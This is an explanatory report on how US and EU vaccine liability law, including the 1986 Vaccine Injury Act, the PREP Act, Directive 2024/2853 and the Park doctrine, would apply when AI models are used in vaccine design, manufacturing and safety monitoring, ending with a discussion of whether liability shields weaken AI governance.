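Lawsuits over the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) vaccine threatened the US supply. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the number of suits rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers withdrew from the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

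Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. An injured person must first petition a federal programme, where the opposing party is the government rather than the manufacturer. The Vaccine Injury Table lists the vaccines covered, their recognised injuries and the period in which each injury should appear. If a listed injury appears within that period, the government must pay unless it proves another cause. For any other injury, the petitioner must prove that the vaccine caused it. The petitioner never has to show that the vaccine was defective. A tax on each dose funds the payments, which cover care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. The payment for a death is $250,000.

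Someone who rejects the programme's judgment can still sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in 1992. The programme denied her parents' claim, and they sued, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective. The Supreme Court ruled against them. The Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The majority reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a side effect, so "unavoidable" would mean nothing if juries could question the design.

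### An AI-designed antigen in court

*Bruesewitz* did not involve AI, but its reasoning does not depend on how a manufacturer arrived at a design. A company that used the top antigen on a model's list unchecked would have the same protection as one that spent a year screening the list for resemblance to human proteins.

Models used in manufacturing are different because the Act protects only properly prepared vaccines. If an inspection camera passes cracked vials and the vaccine inside becomes contaminated, an injured person can sue once the programme has given judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that departures from the licensed manufacturing method are objective evidence of a defect. A company might reply that the licence included the camera and staff used it as approved. That argument would be weak if the vials failed their specification, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

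Using a model to sort safety reports could expose a vaccine manufacturer to a claim that it failed to warn of risks. Manufacturers are generally immune from such claims if they complied with all regulatory requirements, but a manufacturer could lose that immunity if the model left serious reports unread and it missed its reporting deadlines.

All this applies only to vaccines on the Table. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026), a new vaccine is covered once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children, the health secretary adds it to the Table, and Congress taxes it. Since 2016, a vaccine can also qualify through a recommendation for pregnant women. Shingles vaccines, which are mainly for older adults, are not covered, and Merck had to defend suits over its vaccine Zostavax in the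 ordinary courts.

The hypothetical norovirus vaccine would start in the same position. A claimant challenging its design would usually want to show that a safer one was feasible, and the company's own record would list 59 alternatives with the reasons for rejecting them. The claimant could use that record to argue that design 14, for example, might have been safer, and the company could use it to show that someone had considered design 14 and why they rejected it. Many state courts restrict design claims against prescription medicines in any case.

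The supplier of the design model probably has no protection under the 1986 Act. In a 2004 case about the preservative thimerosal, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that making an ingredient did not make Eli Lilly a vaccine manufacturer, and a design model is not even an ingredient. The ABA Journal reports that the court compared thimerosal to a piston, which is part of an engine but not itself an engine. An injured person would still have to persuade a court that the software was a product or that its supplier was careless, and that the model's output caused the injury despite the later human decisions and trials.

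### Emergency vaccines

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 gives much wider protection. Once the health secretary has issued a declaration for a disease or threat, it bars nearly all claims for losses connected with a covered product, including its design, clinical testing and manufacture. "Manufacturer" includes contractors and anyone who supplies a product, service or research tool used in design or development, so an AI supplier is probably immune too. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority*, expressly counts computer software as a research tool, but that definition applies only within that section.

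The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct". The claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. This standard is stricter than recklessness, so executives who released batches after a reviewer warned them that nobody had tested the potency model on weak batches might be reckless and still be immune. Where federal medicines law regulates the conduct, the claimant can use the exception against a manufacturer only after the government has taken successful enforcement action.

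Injured people can apply to a separate federal programme instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, they generally have one year from vaccination to apply, and they cannot appeal to a court. The programme pays medical expenses, lost income and a death benefit, but nothing for pain and suffering. By March 2026 it had decided 6,827 claims about COVID-19 vaccines and found 95 eligible, or 1.4 per cent, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF. The 1986 programme has found 48 per cent of its decided petitions compensable. The gap is an imperfect measure of the programmes' relative generosity, because the older programme now receives many claims for shoulder injuries, which are on its Table.

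| Vaccine in the United States | Where an injured person starts | Suit over the design | Suit over a badly made batch | Is the AI supplier shielded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the 1986 Act's Table, such as polio | Federal no-fault programme | Barred | Possible after the programme's judgment | Probably not |
| Under an emergency declaration, such as COVID-19 | Emergency programme | Only for willful misconduct | Only for willful misconduct | Probably |
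| Neither, such as shingles | Ordinary courts | Possible, but many states restrict it | Possible | No |

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Both Acts retain their central protections, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said in 2025 that he would overhaul the 1986 programme. ProPublica reported that experts had warned that drastic changes could drive manufacturers out of the market.

In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed in April. If the schedule took effect, the secretary might try to remove some of those vaccines from the Table. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether he has that power. If he removed them, people could sue their makers directly, and the makers might still owe the tax. A developer that chooses an antigen today therefore can't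 be sure which liability rules will apply when the vaccine reaches children.

COVID-19 vaccines remain under the emergency programme until the end of 2029. The health department planned to propose a table of injuries presumed to be caused by COVID-19 vaccines, with the proposal due in November 2026 and comments open until January 2027, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026), a bill from July, would let people who received those vaccines use the 1986 programme.

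In October the department also announced a clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Paying for reports will probably increase their number and change their mix, so a company that sorts reports with a model trained on earlier ones should retest the model.

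### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union gives vaccine makers no general immunity from liability. A 1985 directive makes producers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Those placed on the market earlier stay under the old rules, so two doses of the same vaccine could fall under different directives.

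A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A rare side effect listed in the leaflet does not usually make a vaccine defective. Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after its sale and, if the product is meant to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The last factor most obviously covers products such as smoke alarms, but a lawyer could also apply it to a vaccine too weak to prevent disease.

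The new rules on evidence may matter more in practice. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The directive's recitals mention machine learning and the link between a medicine and an illness as examples of such complexity. The company can rebut these presumptions, and this is much easier if it kept a record of the model version, the inputs and the reviewer's reasons.

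Software now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer of a defective vaccine is liable whatever software was used to design it. To recover from the AI supplier as well, a claimant would have to show that the model was itself defective and caused the injury. The directive also covers makers of defective components. An antigen-ranking model is not obviously a component, because it is neither integrated into the vaccine nor connected to it, so courts will have to decide whether it counts as one.

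Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when they sold the product. AI could make this defence harder to use. If a model widely available in 2027 would have flagged an antigen's resemblance to a human protein, a company that never ran it will struggle to argue that the danger was undiscoverable.

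The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants who must prove fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal has fairly little effect on vaccine injury claims, because the proposal's disclosure rules covered only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which excludes most vaccine work, and EU product liability rules do not require proof of fault. It matters more for claims against users of AI, such as clinics, than for claims against manufacturers.

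### Volunteers in trials

People who join a trial before a vaccine is licensed take the most uncertain risk, and their protection depends heavily on where they live. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires member states to have a system, such as insurance or a guarantee, for compensating volunteers harmed by a trial. The UK also requires insurance or indemnity. Some policies pay only if negligence is proven, so volunteers should check the terms before signing the consent form.

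US federal law does not generally require sponsors to compensate injured volunteers. If a trial involves more than minimal risk, the consent form must explain whether compensation and treatment are available, but the sponsor may offer no compensation. The form may not ask volunteers to give up their legal rights. If the norovirus vaccine paralysed a Phase 1 volunteer, the 1986 programme would not cover the injury, because the vaccine would not be on the Table. The volunteer would have to rely on any compensation the sponsor had promised, health insurance or a lawsuit.

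In an emergency, the PREP Act's liability protection can cover an experimental vaccine that the FDA has allowed into trials. A volunteer injured by a badly chosen dose might then be unable to sue and could claim only from the emergency compensation programme. A sponsor that wants to treat volunteers fairly can promise no-fault compensation in the consent form, and the promise should cover injuries caused by model errors as well as side effects.

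### Punishment

Whether anyone broke the law is a separate question from compensation. In the United States, an executive can be convicted of a crime under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act without taking part in the violation or knowing about it. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him, and he left the matter to subordinates he considered dependable. A later inspection still found rodents. A jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

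Prosecutors must show that the executive had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent it. A first offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. Two executives of an egg company were each sentenced to three months in 2015 over a salmonella outbreak, although they denied knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

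A vaccine made in breach of GMP is legally adulterated even if every dose is sound. The head of a company that released batches based on an unvalidated potency model could therefore be charged before anyone was hurt. Blaming the model would be a poor defence, because the executive could have refused to use it. The case is harder if a well-validated model passes a batch that is too weak. The batch may still be adulterated, and an executive who took every reasonable care might not be able to prove they were powerless to prevent the violation. Prosecutors seldom bring such cases, and they may become rarer because an executive order of May 2025 describes strict-liability regulatory offences as "generally disfavored".

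In Europe, criminal penalties for breaching medicines law come mainly from national law and vary by country. EU law requires each country to enforce the duties of the Qualified Person, who certifies batches, through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A country may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as it opens proceedings. A Qualified Person who certified a batch without ordering the laboratory test after a model returned "undecided" could lose the right to practise and, in some countries, face prosecution, even if their employer paid the legal costs.

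For medicines licensed through the EMA, the Commission can also fine the company that holds the licence up to 5 per cent of its EU turnover for breaches that include failures in safety monitoring. The EMA opened its first investigation under these rules in 2012, after inspectors found that Roche had not assessed about 80,000 reports from a US patient programme. The case did not involve AI, but a model used to sort reports could cause the same breach if it ranked some so low that nobody assessed them.

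### Dividing the loss by contract

If a supplier updates a hosted potency model without notice and the manufacturer has to recall a batch at a cost of €40 million, their contract largely determines who bears the loss. A warranty is a promise about the model, such as that it will match the tested version. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from a specified event. A cap limits the total that one side can owe the other. Software suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. If the licence costs €200,000 a year, such a cap would limit the manufacturer's recovery to 0.5% of its loss.

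It makes sense to assign each risk to the company that can control it. The supplier should bear the cost of unannounced changes and of known faults that it concealed, and its liability cap should be higher for these. The manufacturer should bear the cost of using the model on products it was never tested on. Insurance matters as much as the contract's wording, because a €40 million indemnity is worth little from an uninsured start-up with €2 million in the bank.

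A vaccine sponsor's contracts with manufacturers and research organisations divide liability between the parties. A contract manufacturer may offer to replace a failed batch or refund its price, but refuse to cover the sponsor's lost sales. A research organisation that runs a trial may accept liability for its own negligence and ask the sponsor to cover injuries from the vaccine. If the organisation uses a model to clean the trial data, the contract should state who pays to repeat the analysis if the model deletes valid records. Otherwise each side can argue that the other should pay.

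Agreements between a manufacturer and its suppliers bind only the companies that sign them. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. It can compensate that person and then try to recover the money from the supplier, unless the supplier is a small software company that it has agreed not to pursue.

Regulators also generally hold a company responsible for work it contracts out, because the licence or trial approval belongs to that company. If it could sign away its duties, it could hand the riskiest work to a contractor with no assets or reputation to lose. EU law lets a sponsor delegate tasks but not its responsibility for the trial. US rules let a sponsor transfer specified obligations in writing to a research organisation, which then faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would if it fails to meet them. The sponsor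 keeps any obligation the document doesn't list. An AI model supplier that has taken on no such obligation will usually have no direct dealings with the FDA, so the agency will question the sponsor.

### Whether liability shields weaken AI governance

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, but the 1986 Act removes much of that reason for vaccine design. Its tax is 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, regardless of the maker's safety record, so screening AI designs carefully does not lower it. In *Bruesewitz*, the dissenting justices doubted that federal agencies alone could spur enough improvement in vaccines. The majority called that view "probably questionable, but surely beside the point", because Congress had already made the choice.

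The liability shield also reduces what outsiders learn. In an ordinary lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can demand the company's files. In the federal programme, the injured person files against the government and doesn't have to prove a defect, so there is rarely a reason to examine how the company chose its antigen.

Defenders of liability shields can point to the 1980s, when litigation drove two of three DTP manufacturers out of the market. They also argue that licensing, inspection and reputation give companies other reasons to be careful. A developer whose antigen fails in Phase 3 loses years of investment, and a factory that fails an inspection may have to stop production. These losses are larger and more certain than those from most lawsuits. But these incentives do not work equally well for every use of AI.

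Incentives to take care are strongest in manufacturing. Inspectors can ask for the validation file of a potency model, and people injured by a badly made batch can still sue under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The incentives are weakest for a rare harm that originates in the design. Neither the GxP codes nor the FDA's draft guidance on AI covers the choice of an antigen, and trials would probably miss such a harm. If the vaccine is on the Vaccine Injury Table, injured people also cannot sue over a design defect. The main remaining incentive is reputation, which depends on somebody tracing the harm back to the design.

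Emergency products are a harder case because the PREP Act's liability shield also covers manufacturing. Emergent's failures in Baltimore show that inspections and concern for reputation can be too weak to prevent errors when a company is under pressure to deliver doses, but they don't show that lawsuits would have worked better. The contaminated batch never reached the public, so no patient had an injury to sue over, and the risk of losing valuable contracts did not deter the company.

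The case against liability shields is therefore strongest for antigen design and for recklessness in emergencies. But abolishing the shields could bring back the shortages of the 1980s and leave injured people to fight manufacturers in court. Congress could instead protect a company from claims about a vaccine's design only if it keeps records of the models it used, the harms it screened for and the warnings it overruled, and gives them to the FDA on request. The 1986 Act already ties protection against claims about inadequate warnings to regulatory compliance. Lawyers would argue over whether a company's records were complete, but a judge could decide that without asking a jury how the vaccine should have been designed.
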